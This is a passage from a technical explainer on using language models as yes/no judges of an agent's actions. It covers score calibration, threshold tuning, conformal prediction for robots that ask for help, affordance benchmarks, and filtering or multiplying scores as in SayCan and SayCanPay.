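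Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with their tool questions. Within a model family, larger models were generally better at telling cases apart, but size didn't determine how strict they were. For example, two versions of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of the neutral point. Of the 21 models whose strictness the researchers could measure well, 18 answered yes too rarely, and the typical model answered yes for only about half of the helpful actions. A model's strictness on this test didn't predict its strictness on three of four other tests, so a threshold that suits one environment may not suit another.

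### When few actions are useful

In the mug trajectory, 70% of the labelled actions were useful, because the agent had already chosen them. The share is much lower among the commands that a judge has to filter. Suppose a state has 40 available commands, of which 2 are useful, and the judge passes 90% of useful commands and 10% of useless ones. On average, 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 useful commands and 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 useless ones pass. The judge's precision, the share of passed commands that are useful, is then 1.8 / 5.6, or 32%. On a test set with equal numbers of useful and useless commands, the same judge would have a precision of 90%.

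The stricter judge, which passes 60% of useful commands and 1% of useless ones, lets through an average of 1.2 useful commands and 0.38 useless ones, so 76% of what passes is useful. But it also rejects 40% of useful commands. If it rejected the two useful commands independently, it would reject both in 16% of states, leaving the agent with no useful command to choose.

In a related error, Jev gives "yes" too much probability when most answers should be no. Deußer and colleagues gave it texts with many possible labels, such as 28 emotions, and asked a separate yes/no question about each label. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.21, although "yes" was right only 4% of the time. Jev answers each question separately, without the information that usually only one or two labels apply. A program that asks a separate question about each of 40 commands creates the same situation.

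Tuning the threshold can recover much of the loss. The researchers chose a threshold for each question using 1,000 labelled examples and applied it to new ones. In a search for unfair clauses in terms of service, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75. For the 28 emotions, the median tuned threshold was 0.86. Tuning did not help in a test on German consumer contracts, where 0.5 was already the best threshold. The AUC there was only 0.78, and changing the threshold does not improve the ranking that AUC measures.

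### P(True) and the effects of later training

Asking a model how likely its own answer is to be correct goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, showed it the answer again, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the name P(True) for the probability the model gave to (A). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers.

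Those were mostly base models, which have learned only to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why such models tend to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives its answers 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time. It could then predict its training text better by lowering that probability, and long training should remove such easily fixed errors. The explanation applies only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. In the paper's experiments, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated either way.

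*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on exam questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Using the chat template raised the error by another 2.7 points. The calibration error of P(True) rose from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 0.19 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B.

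The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when the same answer was in a user's message. With P(True), the difference averaged 16 percentage points. So if the judge and the agent are the same model, the program should put the agent's actions in the user's message. The experiment didn't cover actions, but the change takes no extra work.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks that reward confident guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), reasoning models were better calibrated when the training reward included a calibration term than when it rewarded only correct answers. However, Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that models trained with such methods are still overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of data.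 An agent's environment may well be unfamiliar, so these models' scores still need testing.

### Recalibrating the scores

If a judge ranks well but its scores are too high, too low or too extreme, a small formula can correct them. Platt scaling converts each score to log-odds L and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b))

where a program chooses a and b to fit the labelled tuning cases. The number a stretches or shrinks the scale, and b shifts it toward yes or no. (This shift does the same job as subtracting the score of an empty prompt, but it relies on labels.) As long as a is positive, the correction can't change the ranking or the AUC.

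Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Kadavath and colleagues used it on a model trained with human feedback that looked badly overconfident, and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three tests. At that temperature, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.83. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so this method doesn't help a filter that uses 0.5 as its threshold. Such a filter needs a shift, which Dong and colleagues chose using 50 labelled examples per test. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, the shift worked as well as a more elaborate method that altered the model's internal activations.

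Shifting the log-odds can also correct for a change in the share of useful actions. Suppose a judge is well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of useful and useless actions, but the agent uses it where only 2 of 40 commands are useful. The odds that a command is useful have fallen from 1:1 to 1:19, so the program should subtract ln 19 = 2.94 from the log-odds. A score of 0.90 then becomes 0.32. This correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. If the useless commands also look more useful than those in the test set, the corrected scores will still be too high.

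### A robot that asks for help

Sometimes a designer wants a guarantee that the right action will pass the threshold. Conformal prediction can provide one without requiring calibrated scores. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should consult a person. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, for example, the robot should ask. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

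1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program reads the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from labelled cases. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, the program sorts the 400 probabilities that the model gave to the right options and takes the 60th lowest as the threshold. For N cases and a permitted failure rate ε, the general rule is to take the value ranked ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ from the top, which is the 341st here. The right option in a new case will then pass at least 85% of the time. (Ren and colleagues adjusted the permitted failure rate so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular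 cases they had collected.)

The guarantee still holds with a weaker model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen experiment, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without any help, and it asked for help in 67% of cases. GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, had the same rate of correct plans in a test without the robot, but help was needed in 86% of cases.

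The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and are independent of each other. A multi-step task violates this, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one case and represented it by the lowest probability given to any of its right actions. With a target of 75%, the robot had the right plan in 76% of 50 trials, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them. The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly, the text to describe all the relevant objects, and the robot to be able to carry out the chosen action. For multi-step tasks, labelling the 400 cases took about four hours.

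The same calculation works for a yes/no score. Given 99 labelled useful actions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 10th-lowest score among them. This guarantees recall but not precision, so any number of useless actions may also pass. The filter also changes which states the agent reaches, so the designer should collect new cases with the filter on and check that 90% of useful actions still pass.

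### Cheap stress tests

Some faults show up without any labels, when a small change to the prompt moves the score in a way it shouldn't.

| Change | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | It stays about the same |
| Ask the opposite question | The two scores add up to about 1 |
| Shuffle the listed options, or write "No or Yes" | It stays about the same |
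| Add an irrelevant action, such as picking up a spoon | The new action ranks near the bottom |
| Change the history so that the mug is already hot | "Put mug in cabinet" scores much higher |

A demanding test is to ask a question and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked whether each of three possible labels applied to each of 160 texts, and whether it did not. Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B's differed by 0.122 with written probabilities and by 0.293 with token probabilities. Going by token probabilities, Qwen answered no to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs. If a judge did this with actions, whether an action passed would depend on how the designer worded the question. All of the study's calls to Jev, including repeats, cost less than eight cents.

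They also found that Jev's yes/no answers differed by 0.09 on average from the probabilities it gave the same labels in a multiple-choice question, so designers shouldn't reuse a threshold tuned for one format in the other. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) used problems with known exact probabilities, and Jev's yes/no answers came closer to those probabilities than its multiple-choice answers did. Equivalent versions of the same problem could still produce different answers.

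A reversed question can also show whether a judge is cautious or just prefers the word "No". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means that the agent should act. For four of the models, a preference for "No" explained nearly all their apparent caution. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after the researchers removed that preference.

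Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 2,207 exam questions that require calculation. Its accuracy was 94.3% both before and after they shuffled the options. When they removed the question and left only the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The equivalent test for an agent's judge is to remove the goal. If the scores barely change, the judge is rating how plausible the actions are, regardless of the question it was given.

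A judge's scores can be consistent and still wrong. If a judge gave the cold mug 0.79 in every wording and order, it would pass most of these tests, and only the version with a hot mug might reveal the error.

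## Which actions models judge well and which they misjudge

Much of the evidence about models' mistakes in judging actions comes from experiments without an agent. Researchers give a model a sentence about an event, or a question about an object, and compare its answer with what people think. Accuracy differs a lot between kinds of action, and it also depends on the method used to get the answer from the model. Researchers have disagreed about that method since 2023.

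### Asking a question or measuring a sentence

A researcher can test whether a model treats an event as plausible by asking the model, or by measuring how likely it is to produce a sentence that describes the event. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. One test used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". To measure probability directly, they gave the model the first four words and checked whether "arrow" was more likely than "interview". To test prompting, they asked the model which word was more likely to come next, using three wordings of the question.

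The direct measurement was nearly always the most accurate on this test and on others covering grammar and word prediction. The exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well on plausibility with one of the prompts.

Those prompts were about the next word. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used prompts about how plausible the event was. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

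| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the sentence | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose the more plausible of the two | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Rate each from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes/no question with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plain yes/no question | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the prompts, although they assigned the plausible sentence a higher likelihood in 71% to 79% of these pairs. The last row uses a stricter test than the others, because the model had to answer "Yes" to one sentence and "No" to the other. A model that tended to answer "Yes" would fail this test even if it gave the plausible sentence a higher score, and an agent that chooses the top-scoring action needs only that higher score.

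Two studies from 2026 score yes/no questions by ranking and cover much larger models. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) uses pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". It counts a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence gets the higher yes/no score.

| Model | Likelihood of the sentence | Yes/no score |
|---|---|---|
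| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |

The older result is reversed in the large models. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Mistral 7B. The tuned Gemma's fall to 58.9% also matters when scoring actions by their likelihood. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may reflect the chat format the model learned.

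*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found that asking a separate yes/no question about each sentence worked worse than comparing likelihoods or having the model choose between two sentences. The test was whether models could judge which word should be stressed. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is wrong. Pasternak tried 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 such pairs. Gemma 4 31B was right up to 95.3% of the time when it saw both sentences and had to choose, well above its result with likelihoods. Results for the yes/no questions fell to around chance when random symbols replaced the capitals and italics. A leaning toward "Yes" can't explain the poor yes/no results, because the scoring rule compared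 the log-odds of the two sentences. Pasternak acknowledges that the wording of the question might explain them.

A likely reason for the difference is that "these book" is wrong by itself, while a badly stressed sentence is only worse than an alternative that the model doesn't see. Many questions about an agent's actions also depend on a comparison with unseen alternatives. Listing the other available commands before asking about one of them might help, though neither study tested actions or events. The two studies make it likely that large models can now answer plausibility questions better than the 7-billion-parameter models of 2024 did, but they don't show how much better.

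### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of sentence pair. For each kind, the table gives the implausible sentence from an example pair and the range of accuracy across the models, measured by likelihood.

| Implausible sentence | Kind | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | impossible | 93–97% | 100% |
| The boy tutored the nanny | unlikely | 71–82% | 95% |
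| The actor won the battle | unlikely | 91–93% | 99% |

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the gap between the first two rows in earlier models. The models did nearly as well on the third row, where an actor winning a battle is only unlikely, as on the first, where a laptop buying a teacher is impossible. Being unlikely rather than impossible therefore doesn't explain why the middle row is harder. The reason is probably that both sentences contain the same words and either person could play either part. Most household commands don't have this problem, because swapping the objects gives an impossible action, such as putting a cabinet in a mug. "Pour the jug into the glass" and "pour the glass into the jug" do have it, because both actions are possible.

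For an affordance, the important distinction is between strange actions and actions that can't work. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. One phrase describes chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). In all five models they tested, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama 3 (70 billion), the average likelihood of the endings fell in that order. They also followed OLMo-7B through its training. The distinction between improbable and impossible endings emerged later than the other two, so it seems to be the hardest of the three to learn from text.

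People don't separate the improbable from the impossible perfectly either. When 149 participants sorted the phrases, they agreed with the researchers' label for 55% of the improbable ones and 63% of the impossible ones. Most of the disagreement was about degree. They agreed on whether a phrase described something possible for about 91% of the improbable phrases and about 87% of the impossible ones. A test set of borderline actions therefore needs several labellers per action, and a judge that disagrees with a single labeller on one case in ten may be no worse than another person.

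The wording of the question matters here too. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. Improbable events averaged 45.6 and impossible ones 5.0. If a judge answers similarly, asking "Is this likely?" and discarding scores below 0.5 will rule out the improbable option, snow, along with the impossible one, fire. "Would this work?" is a better question when an agent needs a substitute for ice.

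Models may also represent this boundary more accurately than their sentence likelihoods suggest. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activations on the same kind of phrases. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for its partner and averaged the differences. The average gives a direction in the model's activations, for example from impossible to improbable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In five models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this was on average at least as accurate as comparing likelihoods, and sometimes much more accurate. A poor likelihood result therefore doesn't prove that a model can't distinguish the categories. The method needs labelled pairs and access to the model's internals, so it can't replace a question to a closed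 model.

### Ordinary uses of objects

The largest test of everyday affordances, *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), uses yes/no questions. It contains 2,368 combinations of a sentence and an object mentioned in it, such as bangles in "All the women in India wear bangles". Each combination has questions about 15 actions, including grasping, throwing, riding and sitting on the object. Three trained annotators each answered all 35,520 questions. The models got the sentence and a question of the form "can a human grasp bangles?".

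| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 33% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Falcon 40B | 43% | 47% |
| Random baseline | 18% | – |

In these figures, a right action counts only if it scores higher than every wrong action for the same object, so the figures can be very low even when a model answers most of these easy questions correctly. An object has about two right actions and 13 wrong ones on average, and these models' answers were scored as 1 or 0. A right action therefore counts only if the model answers correctly about it and about all 13 wrong actions. If a model answers 90% of the individual questions correctly and its errors are independent, this happens 0.9¹⁴ = 23% of the time.

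This problem affects graded scores less. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, got 64% with its entailment scores. So the chat models probably scored low partly because their answers were rounded to yes or no, and using the probability of "Yes" might have raised their scores somewhat. In a small separate check, three untrained people were right in 88% of cases, but that figure may not be comparable with the models' scores because the check may not have used the same strict measure.

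One of the smaller models ranked sitting as the top action for "table salt", apparently because of the word "table". The top answers for "the window sill" were looking through it and watching it. Both mistakes come from relying on a word's associations instead of identifying the object. GPT-3.5 tended to make more errors on the objects that annotators disagreed about, and some of those cases are arguable. Some annotators asked whether "throw" was a valid answer for kittens, since a person can lift and throw one.

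All of these models are at least two years old, and the best of them was already behind the leading models of 2024. The dataset is still a useful test, but its published scores are weak evidence of how well a judge chosen today would perform.

### Unusual uses of objects

Current agents more often need help when the usual tool is missing. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 problems of this kind. In one, a person without oven mittens has to take a hot cake out of the oven using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a beach towel. The towel is the right choice. The lid and the hat are included because people associate them with kitchens, so a model that follows associations will choose one of them.

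The table gives the accuracy of 198 people and four models in the second of two experiments. In the harder version, each problem had nine objects instead of four.

| | Four objects | Four objects, each assessed first | Nine objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | – | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.0% | 32.3% |
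| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 52.3% | 35.3% |

When GPT-4o was told to assess each object separately before choosing, its score was not statistically different from people's in either the first experiment (85% against just under 86%) or the second, which used four objects. Without that instruction, it scored 12 points below people in the first experiment and 7 points below in the second. The prompts explain at least some of the difference between these gaps. The first experiment's plain prompt allowed only the object's name, while the second's let the models write more, and they may have used the extra space to reason. A judge that returns a single token is closer to the first case.

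In its written answers, GPT-3.5 rejected using a wig as a broom because a wig is "not a cleaning tool", and it never solved that problem. The newer GPT-4o compared the wig's hair to bristles and solved it every time. GPT-3.5 also noted that a swimming cap keeps water out, but mostly failed to infer that it can keep water in.

Both models failed one problem about cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The options included a peeler and a ruler, and four in five people chose the ruler. The models usually chose the peeler on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp enough, which is true for cutting most things but not a cucumber.

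Twenty problems is a small sample, and running a model on them many times doesn't add variety. The task was also to choose from a list, and a model can rank the towel above the lid while giving both a low yes/no score.

### The present state of the object

You can drink from a mug unless it is broken, and a model that judges actions has to notice such exceptions. Kauf and colleagues tested a similar use of context in a second experiment, with 100 short stories. For example, "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but sensible after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". They compared the probability of "beak" after that sentence with its probability after one that doesn't explain it, such as a remark that the child was cute. Even these small models gave the odd word a higher probability after the explanatory sentence in 90% to 99% of the stories.

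Scoring the entire sentence worked less well, at 76% to 84%. Once the surprising word had appeared, the words after it ("and a bright yellow tail") were no longer so improbable, even without the costume. Predictable endings can similarly distort the likelihood of a long command. The instruction-tuned models' yes/no answers followed the general pattern of human answers, but less closely than the likelihood of the key word did.

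So models can account for a circumstance stated outright in the preceding sentence. The cold mug that Jev misjudged is a harder case because the history doesn't include the fact that it is cold.

### The body of the agent

A command that suits a person may be useless to a robot without arms. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested whether models that take images can distinguish these cases, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the latest versions in September 2025. The test had 100 objects in real and computer-generated video, and six imaginary robots, with a humanoid robot for comparison. Each of the six was a cylinder half a metre tall with one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting.

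The models received an image and a short description of the robot, and listed what the robot could do with the objects in view. A program matched the lists with human labels and computed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the humanoid, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. For the other robots, Gemini did best with 0.50. The models did well on pushing and scooping but badly on lifting and cutting.

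Most errors were omissions. Jones and colleagues describe the models as conservative, which would be good for safety but bad for getting things done. For the humanoid, many omissions came from the format. The labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting, but the models often listed other things a person might do, such as throwing a ball or squeezing a soft toy. A yes/no question such as "Can the robot push this ball?" avoids this problem because the model has to judge pushing. For the other robots, the caution looks more real, because the models rarely listed irrelevant actions and often listed no actions at all. Dong and colleagues found similar caution when they asked open models about using tools.

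The models made the opposite error with two of the robots. The lifting robot could raise an object only if it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude listed things lying on the floor. A robot that followed these answers would try to drive under a ball. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models listed a screwdriver, a paint pot and a golf ball, though the golf ball is debatable because it has a plastic cover. The evidence for the lifting result is weak, since only one of the 100 objects was in a position to be lifted.

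### Why they go wrong and what to add to the prompt

One explanation is reporting bias. People seldom write down what everyone knows, and news and stories favour the unusual, so how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. Kauf and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust likelihoods, but they didn't test it, and there is some evidence against a simple version. Hu and colleagues also scored their phrases with a program that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. It couldn't separate probable, improbable and impossible events, but every neural model could, so the neural models had evidently learned something more general than how often people mention each event.

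The explanation fits the cucumber better. Recipes contain a lot about knives and nothing about how well a ruler cuts, and Gjerde and colleagues suspect that such knowledge is hard to get without handling the objects. When the answer depends on a property like this, the prompt can state it ("the ruler is thin and rigid, and the cucumber is soft"). The prompt can also distinguish what works from what is usual ("Answer Yes if the action would work, even if people rarely do it"). A definition might not help, since the one Kauf and colleagues tried left Mistral at chance, but theirs defined plausible events as common ones, which is the wrong standard for an agent.

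The training data also describes human bodies. Jones and colleagues blame this for the results on throwing and squeezing, noting that the models did better with food and sports equipment, which people often handle in photographs, than with construction materials. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured what the models had seen in training, and a length of pipe may be harder to recognise than an apple.

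Describing the robot's body seems to help. All three models judged pushing poorly when the prompt described the robot only as having the capabilities of a human, and better when it described a machine with a mechanism for pushing. But the second prompt also named the action, which may explain part of the gain. In a first trial on the real video, adding a simple description of the task raised the average score for the non-humanoid robots by 0.03 to 0.1.

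The last explanation is that the text leaves out the physical state. Adding pictures did not clearly fix this. In experiments by Adak and colleagues, FLAN-T5-xxl scored 33% from text alone, and a model built on it that also takes images scored 45%. But the researchers had generated the images from the same sentences, so the images added no facts about the objects, and the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the extra training. Showing the substitute tools as pictures instead of words made no significant difference for GPT-4o and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 75% to 47%.

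A picture helps only if it shows the fact that decides the answer and the model can recognize that fact. Stating the fact in text is safer. A program that tracks the environment can put "the mug is cold, the cabinet is open" directly before the question, which makes the cold mug case more like the one with the girl and the canary.

The lifting robot shows how explicit the prompt may need to be. Its description gave its height and mentioned getting underneath, and the image showed where the objects were, but the models still had to work out that a robot half a metre tall can't get under something on the floor. A better prompt would state the conclusion: "I can lift an object only if its underside is at least half a metre above the floor." The program could also ask first whether the underside is high enough, and ask about lifting only if the answer is yes.

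## Choosing or excluding actions while the agent works

In the attempt where the agent put the mug away cold, Jev scored each action based on the steps up to that point. It gave 0.23 to going to the microwave, 0.20 to opening it and 0.42 to heating the mug. A filter that dropped every command below 0.5 would have removed all three, and without them the agent can't heat anything. Choosing the highest-scoring action would also have gone wrong, because putting the cold mug in the cabinet got 0.79. The harm a bad score does depends partly on the rule that turns scores into actions.

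### Four rules

The table assumes a state with 35 available commands.

| Rule | Cost per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the command with the highest score | 35 yes/no questions | The agent follows a tempting command, often repeatedly |
| Drop commands below a threshold and let the agent choose from the rest | 35 questions and the agent's own choice | The filter drops the only right command |
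| Multiply each score by another signal, then take the highest product | 35 questions and 35 values of the other signal | One factor is wrongly close to zero and vetoes a good command |
| Use the scores to steer a search through possible futures | Often hundreds of questions and predictions | The search finds a plan that works only in the model's predictions |

The highest-score rule makes the agent repeat failed commands because it doesn't account for failure. If a command has no effect, the observation stays the same, the scores barely change, and the same command gets the highest score again.

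Another problem with multiplication is that the factor with the wider range dominates. If one factor runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other from 0.001 to 0.9, the first hardly affects the choice, even if it is more accurate.

Search takes a lot of computation because the program has to score commands in states that the agent may never reach. A search that runs 10 times, looks 6 steps ahead and considers 5 commands at each step can require 300 scores and 300 predicted states before the agent acts.

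### Losing the only right action

Excluding the right command usually does more harm than keeping several bad ones. Suppose only one command makes progress at each of six steps, and the filter keeps the right command 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it keeps all six in only 53% of attempts. If the filter instead leaves the right command and four harmless useless ones, an agent choosing at random needs five tries on average to pick the right one. Waiting doesn't bring back an excluded command, because the filter will keep excluding it for as long as the state stays the same.

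The harm a wrong command does depends on the environment. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues calculated how many steps each wrong choice added to the shortest remaining plan. In ALFWorld, 86–90% of wrong choices added at most one step. In TextWorld's cooking games, some wrong choices can't be undone, such as frying an ingredient. An ALFWorld agent should therefore err toward excluding too few commands, while a cooking agent needs a strict check on the few that can't be undone.

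*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple search that tries random sequences of actions until one works. If a task needs one particular sequence of L actions, and n actions are available at each step, the search takes nᴸ attempts on average. If a filter leaves k actions, including all the right ones, the average falls to kᴸ. For a four-step task, filtering 35 commands down to five reduces the average from about 1.5 million attempts to 625. But if the filter excludes any of the four necessary commands, the search never succeeds.

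To remedy this, Khetarpal and colleagues give the excluded actions a small share ε of the probability. Each action that passes the filter then has a probability of (1 − ε)/k, and each of the others has ε/(n − k). With ε = 0.1, the four-step task takes about 950 attempts if the filter was right. If the filter wrongly excluded one necessary command, the task takes about 51,000 attempts, still far fewer than without a filter. They also describe a version that adapts ε to each task, and prove that it needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts in total as the best choice of ε for every task. For four steps (L = 4), that factor is about 30.

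One test of filtering used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and a search used these predictions to run up to four simulations. In one version, the search considered every action. In another, the language model first listed the actions possible in the current state, using conditions such as "nothing is on top of the block". In a third, a program supplied a correct list. These are the averages of four runs with three blocks.

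| Actions that the search considered | Search score | Simulations needed | Model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| The language model's list | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| The program's list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

Without a list, the search never found a rewarding state. The language model's list fixed this but didn't save any calls, partly because making the list also takes calls. For seven blocks, the average reward during execution was 0.21 with the model's list and −0.84 without one. In a separate test with perfect predictions, Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately made the list less accurate, and the search failed badly, especially when it could run only a few simulations. The model in these experiments wrote lists rather than giving yes/no scores, but a yes/no filter that drops a necessary action would cause the same failure.

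### SayCan

The best-known example of multiplication is SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). Their robot had a set of skills it had already learned, each with a short description in words. For every skill, the program multiplied two numbers. Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, write the product as

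score(a) = p_LM(a | goal, earlier actions) · p_aff(a | observation)

The "say" factor, p_LM, is the likelihood that the language model continues the text with the skill's description. The "can" factor, p_aff, estimates whether the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts at a skill trained a function to make this estimate from the current observation. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two factors, then the program added that skill's description to the text and repeated the calculation.

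This example uses the earlier task of putting a heated mug on the table. The robot is holding the cold mug, and the microwave is out of reach. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Say | Can | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat mug with microwave | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| go to microwave | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| put mug on table | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| examine table | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The language model scores heating the mug highest, which is the right idea but impossible from the table. The "can" factor lowers that score to 0.02, so the robot goes to the microwave.

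SayCan doesn't use yes/no questions. Its "say" score measures how likely the words describing an action are, so length and phrasing can distort it. Its "can" score comes from a separate model that needs training on the robot. Multiplying the two scores also does little to prevent actions that are possible but useless. If the "say" score for "put mug on table" had been 0.30, the product would have been 0.29, and the robot would have put the cold mug down.

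Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues also point out that the language model never receives the observation. When a car reaches a "road closed" sign, driving on and turning around are both possible, so the "can" factor doesn't separate the two actions, and the language model has no information about the sign. A yes/no prompt can avoid this problem by describing the sign.

They also rebuilt SayCan with GPT-2 and tested it on ALFWorld's tasks, using images instead of the text descriptions. The percentages are relative to what a perfect agent could complete, because some tasks were broken.

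| Method | Tasks like those in training | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without observations | 35.4% | 22.4% |
| SayCan, learned "can" factor | 36.6% | 19.3% |
| SayCan, perfect "can" factor | 51.2% | 27.8% |
| Images fed directly to the language model | 55.3% | 27.8% |

Multiplication helped a lot when the "can" factor was perfect and hardly at all when the program had to learn it, which shows how much the product depends on that factor. The table is weak evidence about Google's robot, because the last row is the researchers' own method and their version of SayCan used a language model of only 355 million parameters.

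### A third factor for payoff

SayCan scores one step at a time and has no separate estimate of whether a step brings the goal closer. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2024) adds a factor for this, making the score say × can × pay. "Pay" is another trained model's estimate of how well the action serves the goal in the long run.

In one example, an agent has to fetch a box from a locked room. A red key and a green ball are in the agent's room, and the ball is blocking the door. The agent can pick up either one, so the "can" factor is the same for both. Under SayCan, the agent picks up the key first, then has to drop it to move the ball and pick up the key again, which takes nine steps in total. With the third factor, the ball scores 0.24 and the key 0.21, so the agent picks up the ball first and the plan takes seven steps.

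The factors correspond roughly to the judgments in the mug example at the start, with "say" for plausible, "can" for possible and "pay" for useful. But the "can" model learns something about usefulness as well as possibility because of how Hazra and colleagues trained it. Using plans from an expert program, they trained it to pick the expert's next action from a group that also contained actions from later or earlier in the same plan. Picking up the key is possible from the start, but the expert does it third, so the training can count it as a wrong answer for the first step.

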